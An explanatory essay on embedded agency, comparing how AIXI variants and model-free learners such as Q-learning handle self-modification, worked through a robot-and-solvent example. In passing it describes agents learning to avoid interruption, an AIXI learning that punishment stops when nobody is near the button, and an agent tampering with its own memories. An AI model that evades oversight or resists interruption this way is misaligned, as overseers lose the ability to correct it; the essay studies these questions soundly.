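# Embedded agents: does an agent's treatment of changes to itself come from its prior or from its learning rule?

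## Two places where an agent's assumptions about itself can sit

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. For example, a technician can switch off a factory robot, a falling crate can bend its arm, and a chemical leak can change how its motors respond to commands. Much of the mathematics of decision-making instead describes a Cartesian agent, which is designed as if it stood outside its environment and exchanged only actions and percepts (observations and rewards) with it. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that a mind could exist without its body. Every real machine is embedded, but many run Cartesian designs, which have no obvious way to represent the possibility that the world will change the agent.

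Some researchers approach this gap through Bayesian reasoning and ask which possible worlds an agent considers. Others start from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, and ask what quantity an agent's learning rule optimizes. Comparing the two approaches requires some terms from each.

### Returns, priors and targets

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a loop. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment then moves to a new state and delivers a numerical reward. For example, a commuter driving to work sees the traffic, picks a road and finds out how many minutes it takes. Her policy is her rule for picking a road, such as taking the bridge on dry days and the tunnel on wet ones. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, often with later rewards discounted. For the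 commuter, it is minus the number of minutes the drive takes.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For the commuter at a given junction, this is how much driving she still has ahead of her. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the action-value, Q(s, a), as the expected return from starting in state s, taking action a and following the policy thereafter. For the commuter, this is how much driving she has left if she takes the tunnel just this once and drives as usual afterwards. The definition assumes that the agent will keep doing what its policy selects.

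A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of possible worlds it considers, and a prior, which is the weight it gives each world before seeing any data. For example, a doctor might start with a list of six diseases and a rough idea of how common each one is. Test results shift weight towards the diseases that make those results more likely. If the patient has a disease that isn't on the list, no test will lead the doctor to it. Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth when it gives positive weight to the process that generates the data. Universal Bayesian agents aim to meet this condition by using a very broad hypothesis class. AIXI, a theoretical ideal due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, plans with a weighted mixture of all computable environments.

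A model-free learner keeps no list of possible worlds. It keeps estimates and corrects them from experience, usually by a rule of this form:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

Suppose the commuter expects a 30-minute drive, today's drive takes 40 minutes, and her step size is 0.2. Her new estimate is 32 minutes. The rule moves her estimate towards the update target, which here is today's 40 minutes. A target can also be partly an estimate. For example, she could time the drive only as far as the bridge and add her existing estimate for the rest of the way.

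Suppose she misses her exit one morning in five. On-policy learning estimates the drive as she drives it, including the missed exits. Off-policy learning estimates the drive under some other behaviour, usually the best one, in which she never misses the exit. She can do either with the same mornings' records.

### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts the two kinds of agent through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant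 class AIXI with Alexei. They also argue that because Emmy is smaller than the world that contains her, she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it, so the usual assumption that a learner's hypotheses include the true world fails for her.

In *Naturalized Induction*, Rob Bensinger uses the title phrase for the part of this that concerns learning, which is the problem of designing a reasoner whose hypotheses can describe the reasoner itself, including its data and computations, as part of the physical world. He treats it as one angle on two wider questions: what form an artificial reasoner's hypotheses should take, and how much prior weight each should get.

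His earlier post *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) shows why this is harder than adding one more object to a world-model. An imaginary agent called Cai receives a stream of colours and supposes they come from neighbouring tiles in a grid. To test any theory about the tiles against the colours, Cai needs a rule linking the two, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis. One of Cai's theories has a simple bridge and complicated laws for the tiles. Another has simpler laws and a bridge with an exception that makes a grey tile to the north look black. Both fit everything Cai has seen but predict different futures, so Cai needs prior weights for bridges as well as for physics.

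Cai's model of itself is worse. It represents Cai as a single black tile, which could not carry out the computations that produced the model. A designer could hard-code the link between hardware and experience, but Bensinger objects that the designer does not know the link for certain either, and that a fixed link is especially risky when the hardware is likely to change.

### A robot and a solvent

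A small example lets us calculate how much reward is at stake. A robot acts for two steps. At step 1 it can clean its parts with a solvent for a reward of 1, or not use the solvent for a reward of 0. At step 2 it can work for a reward of 5, or idle for a reward of 0. The solvent seeps into the controller. After exposure, the motors idle at step 2 with probability 0.8, whatever action the policy selects, and otherwise carry out the selected action. Rewards are not discounted, and the robot can observe whether it is in the exposed state.

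The example turns on the difference between the intended action, which the policy selects, and the executed action, which in fact occurs. Self-change is any event that alters how the agent's actions come about, such as damage, interruption or overwriting, and it can pull the two apart. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, build this into the standard formalism. An ordinary decision process assumes that a policy π which selects action a in state s with probability π(a | s) also executes it with that probability. They replace the assumption with a separate function, P(a | π, s), for the probability that a is executed in s when the policy is π. For the exposed robot,

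P(work | π, exposed) = 0.2 × π(work | exposed)

and idling takes up the rest. The same function can describe a worn actuator, exploration noise, or a supervisor who overrides the robot by hand.

If the robot always intends to work at step 2, these are the possible outcomes:

| Step 1 | Executed at step 2 | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | Idle | 0.8 | 1 |
| Solvent | Work | 0.2 | 6 |
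| No solvent | Work | 1 | 5 |

The true expected return is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 with the solvent and 5 without it. An agent blind to self-change assumes that at step 2 it will do whatever it then intends, so it computes a return of 1 + 5 = 6 with the solvent and uses it. Its only mistake is at step 1, because once exposed it still does best to intend to work, which yields 1 on average, while intending to idle yields nothing.

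The example has a well-known forerunner in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one of them, an agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 and can drink whisky on the way, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses this task to test robustness to self-modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, models deeper changes, in which agents can alter their own future policy or goals. The solvent damages only the link between selecting an action and carrying it out, which keeps the arithmetic short.

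### Stated and unstated assumptions

A Bayesian version of the robot has two hypotheses: the solvent is harmless, or it overrides the controller with probability 0.8. If w is the prior weight on the second, the expected return is 6 − 4w from using the solvent and 5 from leaving it alone, so the robot uses the solvent exactly when w is below one quarter. The robot's assumption about itself is expressed by w.

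Evidence can also change the robot's beliefs. Suppose w starts at 0.1. The robot uses the solvent, and four times in five it then ends up idle when it intended to work. When that happens, w jumps to 1, because the harmless-solvent hypothesis gave the event probability zero, and the robot avoids the solvent from then on. If w starts at exactly zero, every hypothesis the robot considers gives the event probability zero, and applying Bayes's rule means dividing zero by zero.

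A model-free robot that repeats the two steps many times has no w. It keeps an estimate for "use the solvent" and moves that estimate towards a target after each trial. If the target is 1 plus the reward the robot then actually collected, the estimate settles around 2. The target could instead be 1 plus the highest estimate stored for any action in the exposed state. If the robot records its step-2 rewards under the executed action, that highest estimate is 5, because working gave a reward of 5 every time it really occurred, and the target is 6. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, uses a target of this second kind, while Sarsa, its on-policy relative, uses one closer to the first. Two robots with identical experience and no hypotheses therefore make opposite decisions about the solvent if one uses the first target and the other uses the second.

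The result also depends on which action the robot records each reward under. If it uses the intended action, then intending to work while exposed has earned an average reward of 1, and both targets equal 2. Langlois and Everitt similarly note that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if it had recorded the action it selected before the modification. They also warn against sorting learners by whether they are on-policy or off-policy, because one on-policy variant of Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning.

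One could say that the second robot has an unwritten prior. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* leans towards this view in its notes. On Bensinger's account, the prior is whatever the algorithm does in its first updates, and a reasoner must act as if it had priors even if its designer refuses to talk of them. This seems right about some parts of a model-free learner. The starting values in its table act as a prior, and if the learner takes plain averages, they lose all influence once it has tried each action.

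Unlike an ordinary prior, the update target does not change with data. A robot whose target is 6 will still have a target of 6 after ten thousand bad afternoons. So a closer Bayesian counterpart is probably the hypothesis class, which limits what an agent can learn from evidence, or a prior that puts all its weight on one hypothesis. The comparison is loose, since an update target doesn't describe the world. But the agent behaves as if it does not expect to be changed, even though that expectation is not written anywhere in the program.

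Whether that counts as a fault depends on the change. A supervisor who stops the robot for good reason is formally just like the solvent, and Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can deliberately use the blindness to build agents that do not learn to avoid interruptions. It is still unclear how much a designer gains by moving the assumption from the prior to the update rule. Choosing a suitable update rule might solve the problem of naturalized induction, at least for practical purposes, or it might make the same assumption a prior would, but where it is likely to go unnoticed.

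### Prediction, survival and being read

Discussions of embedded agents easily confuse three problems that need different remedies. The solvent example involves only the problem of predicting self-change. The robot has to predict how likely its executed action is to differ from the intended one, and how much worse the result is when it does. Because the robot survives each exposure, every exposure gives it another data point, and a learner with a suitable target or a suitable prior can learn both by counting outcomes.

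Surviving irreversible self-change is a different problem. If an anvil destroys the robot, there is no later reward to average and no later observation to condition on. The agent has to choose correctly before the first trial, using something other than its own experience of the event. The difficulty can arise even when the agent survives. *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), also by Bensinger, describes an agent that tampers with its own recent memories. Punishing it teaches it little if the tampering makes it forget that it tampered. An update rule that handles the solvent perfectly may not help here, because it needs trials and a record of them.

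An agent may also have to act when something in the world can predict its policy and respond to it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets the payoffs according to what it expects the agent to choose. *Embedded Agency* gives a more everyday example, in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Whether the applicant gets the job depends on whether he would steal if hired, even though he has not yet had a chance to steal anything.

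Nothing in this case damages or overrides the applicant, so an accurate forecast of changes to himself would not help him. In the formalism, the solvent's effect depends only on the robot's state and on what the policy selects in that state, so a designer can redescribe it as an ordinary fact about the environment, namely that trying to work in the exposed state usually fails. Langlois and Everitt note that this is not always possible when the modification depends on the policy as a whole, as when a supervisor first simulates what the agent would do somewhere else and decides on that basis whether to let it act.

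## AIXI: the assumption sits in the hypothesis class

A universal Bayesian agent can represent only facts about the environment, so it has to treat the solvent as an ordinary fact of that kind. The standard example is AIXI, an agent defined as having unlimited computing power and starting out with no knowledge of its particular world. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, but its definition is only a few lines long, so we can point to the exact places where it assumes that the world cannot change the agent.

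### Programs as possible worlds

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In cycle k the agent sends an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept xₖ that includes a reward rₖ. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a computer program that reads actions and prints percepts. The program has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so a percept cannot depend on later actions. One program might print a reward of 5 whenever it reads "work" and 0 whenever it reads "idle". Another might do this only on weekdays.

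Before any data arrive, AIXI gives each program q the weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 12-bit program starts with a quarter of the weight of a 10-bit one. As percepts come in, AIXI discards every program that would have printed something else. The surviving weight defines the mixture:

ξ(x₁…xₖ | a₁…aₖ) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(q) over all programs q that print x₁…xₖ when they read a₁…aₖ

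These programs are deterministic, but Hutter notes that a suitable mixture of probabilistic environments gives the same agent. A law such as "the motors fail with probability 0.8" can therefore count as one hypothesis. He also shows that if the true environment is computable, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, but only for the actions the agent takes.

The Cartesian assumption enters because AIXI gives each program the agent's actions as input, so the program needs no bits to encode them and contains no account of where they come from. Hutter pictures agent and environment as two machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. No hypothesis can describe a chemical that alters the agent's work tape, because the environment cannot write there. And because the environment reads the agent's chosen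 action directly from the shared tape, an intended action and an executed action cannot differ.

### Planning with the mixture

For a plan that runs until cycle m, AIXI chooses its next action by this rule:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [(rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)]

Here max(a) means "take the best action a" and Σ(x) means "add up over every possible percept x". The calculation starts at the right-hand end. For every possible history up to the last cycle, AIXI finds the best final action. It then averages over the percepts that could come just before, finds the best action one cycle earlier, and works back to the present. A chess player who plans like this considers each reply her opponent might make and assumes that she will answer it with her own best move. If she is drinking wine during the game, she is also assuming that it won't impair her later moves.

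AIXI makes the same assumption about itself. Each max in its formula represents a choice by AIXI's future self, and the formula takes that maximum whatever the programs predict. Even if nearly all the weight is on programs in which solvents ruin controllers, AIXI still plans as if its future self will pick the best action.

AIXI is also Cartesian in that it considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. A program could at best output guesses that eventually settle close to AIXI's choices, and it could not tell when they had settled. So AIXI's hypothesis class contains no world with an AIXI in it, and its prior has no grain of truth for any world that AIXI is part of.

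Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, also falls outside the class of programs it considers. Those programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps per cycle, but AIXItl itself needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. Even if l is only 100 bits, about twelve letters of text, that is roughly 10³⁰ times the limit for the programs it considers. Some later versions of AIXI use a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle to include the agent in its own class.

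### The solvent, logged in two ways

A real robot needs a log of its past actions. Its designer can log each command as the planner issues it, or put a sensor on the motors and log what they did. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose AIXI repeats the two-step solvent task many times and plans only to the end of each trial.

With a log of commands, the damage is an ordinary hypothesis, a program that reads "solvent" and then, with probability 0.8, ignores the next command and gives no reward. If AIXI gives this program all its weight, it correctly values the solvent at 2.

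Whether AIXI uses the solvent on the first trial depends on program length. Suppose AIXI has only two hypotheses, that the solvent does damage and that it is harmless, and the damage hypothesis takes b more bits to describe. The damage hypothesis then has weight w = 1/(1 + 2^b). AIXI uses the solvent when w is below one quarter, as in the earlier Bayesian version of the robot. With one extra bit, w is one third, and AIXI leaves the solvent alone. With two, w is one fifth, and AIXI values the solvent at 5.2 and tries it. Describing the damage would surely take more than two extra bits, so AIXI probably tries the solvent at least once.

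As before, the first failure rules out the harmless program. AIXI's full class also contains programs such as "the solvent does damage only on the first use", which further failures rule out. The estimate falls towards 2, and AIXI stops using the solvent once the estimate is below 5.

When the log records movements, a typical trial is recorded as "solvent, idle", with rewards of 1 and 0. A program in which work gives a reward of 5 and idling gives 0 perfectly predicts the rewards in this trial and every later one. The idling cannot count as evidence, because no program assigned it a probability. When AIXI plans the next trial, it takes the better of 5 and 0 for step 2, adds the 1 from step 1, and calculates a total of 6.

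| What the log holds | Step 2 after exposure | Solvent | No solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Movements | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Q-learning gave the same two answers, one when it recorded rewards under the intended action and the other when it recorded them under the executed action. In this example, AIXI's mixture of all computable worlds does no better than Q-learning's small table of averages.

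The prior alone therefore doesn't determine the answer. Both versions of AIXI use the same programs with the same weights, but they differ in what the designer puts in the action slot. The error appears when the planner maximises over something it will not control. A designer could keep the log of movements and replace the maximum at step 2 with a forecast of what the motors will do, which would give the correct value, 2. AIXI's hypotheses contain no such forecast, though some of its variants add one.

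### Can AIXI represent its own alteration?

Bensinger is more concerned with changes to the planner itself than with blocked commands. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between him and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reports the states of its transistors, so that it can learn about its hardware as it learns about anything else. Bensinger replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's reports very well but still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, because that assumption is built into the planning formula. AIXI could know about every cell of its memory without ever expecting damage to those cells to change its actions.

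Xia then proposes that engineers teach AIXI to avoid danger. They could stick a magnet to a fuse, let AIXI see its right arm slow down, and punish it whenever it approached something worse. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, which may not be what is dangerous. It would notice that punishment stops when nobody is near the button, and it would not be punished for approaching hazards the trainers had never thought of.

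People can often manage without such lessons. Someone who sees a stranger take a drug and become confused expects the drug to confuse her too, because she thinks she is the same kind of thing as the stranger. AIXI can learn what the drug does to the stranger, but it has no hypothesis in which it is itself a brain that the drug could affect.

Xia's better argument is that AIXI's class contains every computable reasoner, including any that models itself as part of the physical world. If such a reasoner predicts better, AIXI should come to rely on it. Bensinger accepts that the class contains this reasoner, but AIXI favours the shortest programs that reproduce its percepts. For every program that treats AIXI's body as ordinary matter, he expects a shorter one that fits the past equally well but predicts wrongly when the body changes. In the comments he adds that AIXI can consider every way the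 world could be, but not every way AIXI itself could be located in the world.

Two commenters debate the claim about length, though neither offers a calculation. Cyan doubts it because a program that applies the laws of physics everywhere except to one lump of matter has to specify which lump, and that should make the program longer. In reply, itaibn0 argues that all of AIXI's programs have to specify the lump anyway, because that is where the actions and percepts are.

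Bensinger blames AIXI's prior. He says that AIXI is meant to go wrong only when it lacks data, and contrasts it with AIμ, Hutter's name for an agent that knows the true environment from the start. The solvent example suggests that this diagnosis is incomplete. If we give AIμ the log of movements and the true law that connects movements to rewards, it has no false beliefs about the environment and nothing left to learn. It still values the solvent at 6, because its formula, like AIXI's, takes a maximum at step 2. Better weights on environments would not fix this. The agent would need hypotheses about its own actions and a planner that used them.

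### Replies from AIXI's defenders

Bensinger showed drafts of his criticism to three AIXI researchers and posted their comments anonymously. One called the dialogue good philosophy and more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI. Another, responding to an earlier version of the argument, rejected it. This researcher imagined an environment that changes after cycle 718, so that one action has the effect a different action used to have, and argued that this is just another environment. AIXI would think it had moved its left arm, see the right arm stretch out instead, and learn the new rule.

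On this view, AIXI's hypothesis class already includes every computable scrambling of its actions or sensors, and a scrambling that no program can describe would defeat computable agents too. The specialist adds that people don't fully understand their own workings either, but they can learn how their observations depend on their past actions and observations, as AIXI does.

This reasoning, which gave 2, seems right for a log of commands. The specialist extends it to changes in the chip that AIXI runs on, if they amount to a computable transformation of its actions. But AIXI can learn the transformation only if it knows the original actions. If a chemical reaches the circuits that do the maximising, or the memory that holds the log, there may be no correct command left to record. AIXI would then read the altered commands as its own choices. One proposed modification avoids this by having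 AIXI recompute what it would have chosen.

V_V, another commenter on the dialogue, points out that some programs in AIXI's class respond to its actions up to some point, then stop responding to them and pass control to a subroutine. AIXI could use such a program to represent the loss of its controller, but it would still need a reason to give the program much weight. V_V suggests that humans get such a reason from both inborn expectations and teaching, and that something similar could work for AIXI.

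Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, summarises Hutter's own reply in another comment. Someone who writes on paper can read the words and see her hand holding the pen. An AIXI with a camera would likewise see the results of its actions, and the short programs that predict what it sees would include a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores the actions. Hutter therefore expects the problem not to matter in practice. Wyeth reports elsewhere that Hutter also points out that people long believed they had immaterial souls and mostly got along fine.

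The camera helps if the log records commands, because AIXI can see that it told the arm to move and the arm stayed still. But if the log records movements, the camera footage always matches the log, so AIXI sees no discrepancy.

Pain and parental supervision also protected human dualists. Cyan remarks that without supervision, his or her own children would have been maimed or killed long ago. The survival of human dualists is therefore good evidence that a Cartesian reasoner can survive when something else makes it careful, but weaker evidence that it could survive by reasoning alone.

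Wyeth agrees that something like pain would be wise, and suggests that designers could supply it as a negative reward. In the solvent example, if contact with the solvent carries a penalty of p, the AIXI with the log of movements values the solvent at 6 − p and leaves it alone once p is above 1. But the designer has to know that the solvent is harmful, so Bensinger's point about hazards that nobody foresaw still applies. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since tried to turn the usual criticisms of AIXI into theorems, mainly for a variant that models its actions and percepts together.

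### Choices that seem to have no effect

Paul Christiano has almost the opposite worry. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he argues that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably learn enough about physics to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and would then behave erratically.

He imagines the agent running on a computer inside an indestructible box, and we can suppose that a wire carries its outputs to the world. The agent can explain the wire's signals with either of two models. In the first, physics governs everything except the wire, where the agent's actions enter from outside. In the second, physics governs the wire too, and the computer produces the signals as any computer would. Both models predict every percept correctly, but the first needs extra code to specify where the actions enter, around 10,000 bits according to the discussion below the post. AIXI would then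 weight the second model more than 10³⁰¹⁰ times as heavily.

The purely physical model ignores the action input, so every action has the same expected return under it. AIXI's choice of action therefore depends only on the other hypotheses, which Christiano expects to be strange. His worry and Bensinger's both come from the free action input. A program can either use that input without explaining its origin, or ignore it and model the signals as the product of physics. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its decision is a physical event and also affects the outcome.

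Wyeth answers that Christiano has the program lengths backwards. Hutter's definition gives every program the agent's actions as input, which adds nothing to the program's length, so while the actuators do what the log says, the log is the shortest explanation of their movements. A commenter on Christiano's post makes a similar point with a repeater station that sends the agent's outputs back to it. A program that repeats the outputs is far shorter than one that ignores them and happens to print the same complicated string. The reply was that a simulation of the physical world already contains the computer in the box, so it includes the outputs without making the program longer.

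AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, which supports Wyeth's argument. To predict the outputs exactly, the purely physical model would have to run the computer in the box. No program can do this for exact AIXI, and for a time-limited version the model would probably exceed the time limit. An approximate model could still predict many of the outputs, but each mistake would reduce its weight, while the log contains no errors as long as the hardware works.

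Wyeth also doubts that AIXI would become erratic if it accepted the purely physical model, because a hypothesis in which actions make no difference adds the same amount to the value of every action. Suppose AIXI gives that model 99.9% of its weight and the rest to the truth about the solvent, with commands in the log. Leaving the solvent alone is then better by 0.001 × (5 − 2) = 0.003. AIXI always takes the action with the highest value, so it would leave the solvent alone.

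But the cancellation doesn't determine which hypotheses share the remaining 0.1%. If the sensible one needs 10,000 extra bits, any strange hypothesis that fits the data, gives actions some effect and needs fewer bits will outweigh it. Wyeth's case therefore depends mostly on his claim about length, which requires the actuators to do what the log says. An exposed robot that logs its commands doesn't meet that requirement, because an order to work succeeds only one time in five.

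## Changing only the prior: AIXI variants that model their own actions

When its log records movements, AIXI values the solvent at 6, partly because none of its hypotheses gives a probability to any action. An obvious repair is to let the hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts and leave the planner unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent Joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed it would fail but had not proved it.

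### One distribution over actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses read actions and print percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses print the whole history: an action, then a percept, then the next action, and so on. Each of them describes a world with the agent in it. Their weighted sum is a single universal distribution, which we can call J:

J(history) = the sum of wᵢ × νᵢ(history) over all hypotheses νᵢ

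Here wᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis νᵢ. To plan, Joint AIXI needs the probability of a percept e given the history so far, h, and a possible action a. It gets this by ordinary conditioning:

J(e | h, a) = J(h, a, e) / J(h, a)

It then uses these probabilities in AIXI's planning formula in place of ξ.

This changes how the agent treats its own choices. The same probability is an average over the hypotheses' predictions, with these weights:

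wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ × νᵢ(h, a) / J(h, a)

The hypotheses' weights depend on the action a, so when the agent considers an action, every hypothesis that assigned it a high probability gains weight. In AIXI, the action is only an input, so considering it does not change the weights.

For example, suppose the commuter used to park outside, and took the tunnel on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. She now parks in an underground garage and can't see the weather. Wet and dry days are equally common. The tunnel takes 30 minutes on dry days and 40 on wet ones, and the bridge takes 35 and 45, so the tunnel is always five minutes faster.

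If she reasons like AIXI, she expects the drive to take 35 minutes through the tunnel and 40 over the bridge, so she takes the tunnel. If she reasons like Joint AIXI, considering the tunnel raises her probability of rain to 0.9, and she expects that drive to take 39 minutes. Considering the bridge lowers the probability to 0.1, and she expects 36 minutes. She therefore takes the bridge, even though her choice doesn't affect whether it rains.

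Evidential decision theory recommends this kind of reasoning. It rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be, while causal decision theory rates an action by what it causes. Joint AIXI applies evidential reasoning to one action at a time. Wyeth and Hutter call it somewhat short-sighted, because its prediction of the next percept ignores the actions it intends to take later.

The reasoning is less odd when the correlation will continue. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defends it for agents that interact with copies of themselves, since an agent's choice is then good evidence of what its copy will choose.

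The effect disappears if the prior treats the agent and the world as unrelated. Suppose every hypothesis pairs a program for actions with a program for percepts, and the prior weights the two independently. An action is then no evidence about the world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an optimal planner with such a prior is equivalent to one that doesn't model its own actions. So predicting its own actions can affect this kind of planner only through what those actions reveal about the world.

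### An environment that copies the agent

Joint AIXI has more to predict than AIXI, and this can make its predictions of percepts worse. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a very simple environment. The agent picks 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to the number it picked:

μ(e | h, a) = 1 if e = a, and 0 otherwise

AIXI's class contains a short program for this environment, so AIXI learns the environment whatever actions it takes. For Joint AIXI, the history is a string in which every bit appears twice, such as 00 11 11 00. A person would quickly notice this pattern.

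Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about such strings by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. It states that for some infinite string of this kind, the probability that J gives to the repeated bit does not converge to 1. The probability keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1, however long the string gets.

The probability J assigns to a run of percepts is the product of its separate predictions, so for this string it shrinks to 0 as the run gets longer. If J gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 each time, the product is below 0.00003 after 100 bits. Under AIXI's mixture ξ, the probability of the same run never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying program always predicts correctly and keeps contributing its prior weight.

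It follows that J's percept predictions do not dominate ξ. One distribution dominates another if it always assigns at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns, and the convergence guarantees of Bayesian learners depend on this property. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ doesn't dominate J's percept predictions either, in which case each would sometimes predict better than the other.

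They also offer a partial repair. Under J, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs halt or compute forever without printing anything more. Normalisation divides each probability by the total so that they add up to 1. Another theorem from the earlier work shows that if a computable rule fixes certain bits of a string from the bits before them, the probability that the normalised J gives to those bits approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses all the others. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that normalised Joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, as long as the percepts never stop.

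Together, the two theorems show that without normalisation, the agent's mistake is to expect its history to end, and that it hardly ever expects the wrong percept. At a bad point in the string, for example, J might assign probability 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong bit, and the remaining 0.399 to the possibility that nothing more appears. Normalisation divides by 0.601, the total for the two bits, which raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.998.

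Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but the problem is open. They also mention a different mixture, which extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis and reweights them only by how well they predict percepts. This mixture dominates AIXI's ξ, so the copying environment cannot defeat it.

We also don't know whether the original failure would occur when Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody has proved it either way. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and the bad string has to be uncomputable. In the copying environment, an agent that understood its situation would pick 1 every time, and J can easily predict an endless row of 1s. But we can't assume that the agent understands its situation, because it has to learn this.

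Meulemans and colleagues argue that Joint AIXI is probably harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses. The histories it helps produce may therefore lie outside its hypothesis class, in which case its prior has no grain of truth.

### The solvent with a forecast

Suppose Joint AIXI repeats the solvent task many times with a log of movements, and plans to the end of each trial. Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss an example like this, but the values below follow from their definitions.

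The environment in this log is deterministic given the recorded actions, so the normalised version is certain to learn it. We also assume that Joint AIXI has learned to predict its own actions and assigns probability 4/5 to idling after exposure.

| Step 2 after exposure | Forecast probability | Reward | Weight in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Idle | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The planner does not use the forecast. Its formula takes the maximum over actions at step 2, so it assumes the agent will work and values using the solvent at 1 + 5 = 6, compared with 5 for not using it. Joint AIXI therefore uses the solvent on every trial, even though it correctly predicts that it will probably idle afterwards. Averaging over the forecast would instead give the solvent a value of 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant, averages in this way, but that requires a different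 planner.

Joint AIXI's evidential weights make the mistake worse, because the planner treats an action it has only imagined as evidence that the solvent is safe. Suppose that before the first trial Joint AIXI gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the solvent causes damage and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it is harmless and the robot will work. When the planner considers working after exposure, the weight of the harmless hypothesis rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36.

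This doesn't change the value of 6, because work earns 5 under both hypotheses. But if damage also led to a repair bill, Joint AIXI would underestimate the chance of having to pay it.

With a log of commands, the problem does not arise. An agent that has learned how often its commands fail values the solvent at 2, as AIXI does. But the rewards then involve chance, so the theorem about deterministic environments no longer guarantees that Joint AIXI will learn them.

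### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI has trouble learning because its hypothesis class may not contain the process that chooses its actions. Adding more programs to the class tends not to help, because an agent that plans over a larger class is also harder to compute.

Two agents that try to predict each other face a similar problem. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player runs the other's program to predict its move, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches an answer.

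In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which can stop this regress. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may consult the oracle too. For every T and x there is a number q such that the oracle answers yes when p is below q and no when p is above q. When p equals q, it may answer at random. If T always finishes with an output of 0 or 1, q is the probability that T outputs 1.

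The random answers prevent a paradox. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that queries the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, and then produces the other one. Any fixed answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program produces each output with probability one half, and the oracle's answers are consistent. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

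An agent can estimate q to any precision by asking about one half, then one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions leave an interval about 0.001 wide. The agent can use these estimates to predict each program in its class, average the predictions and choose a best action. A program with access to the oracle can do all of this, so the agent belongs to its own hypothesis class. Its prior has a grain of truth even in a world that contains other agents of the same kind.

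Wyeth and colleagues use this to prove that if Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game, their play converges towards a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. They prove a similar result for players who don't know the game but use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random according to its weight, acting on it for a while, and then picking again.

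Reflective AIXI is AIXI with this larger hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter think it resolves the problems they found in Joint AIXI, because the agent's actions now come from a process that its hypotheses can describe. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than any shown for AIXI itself.

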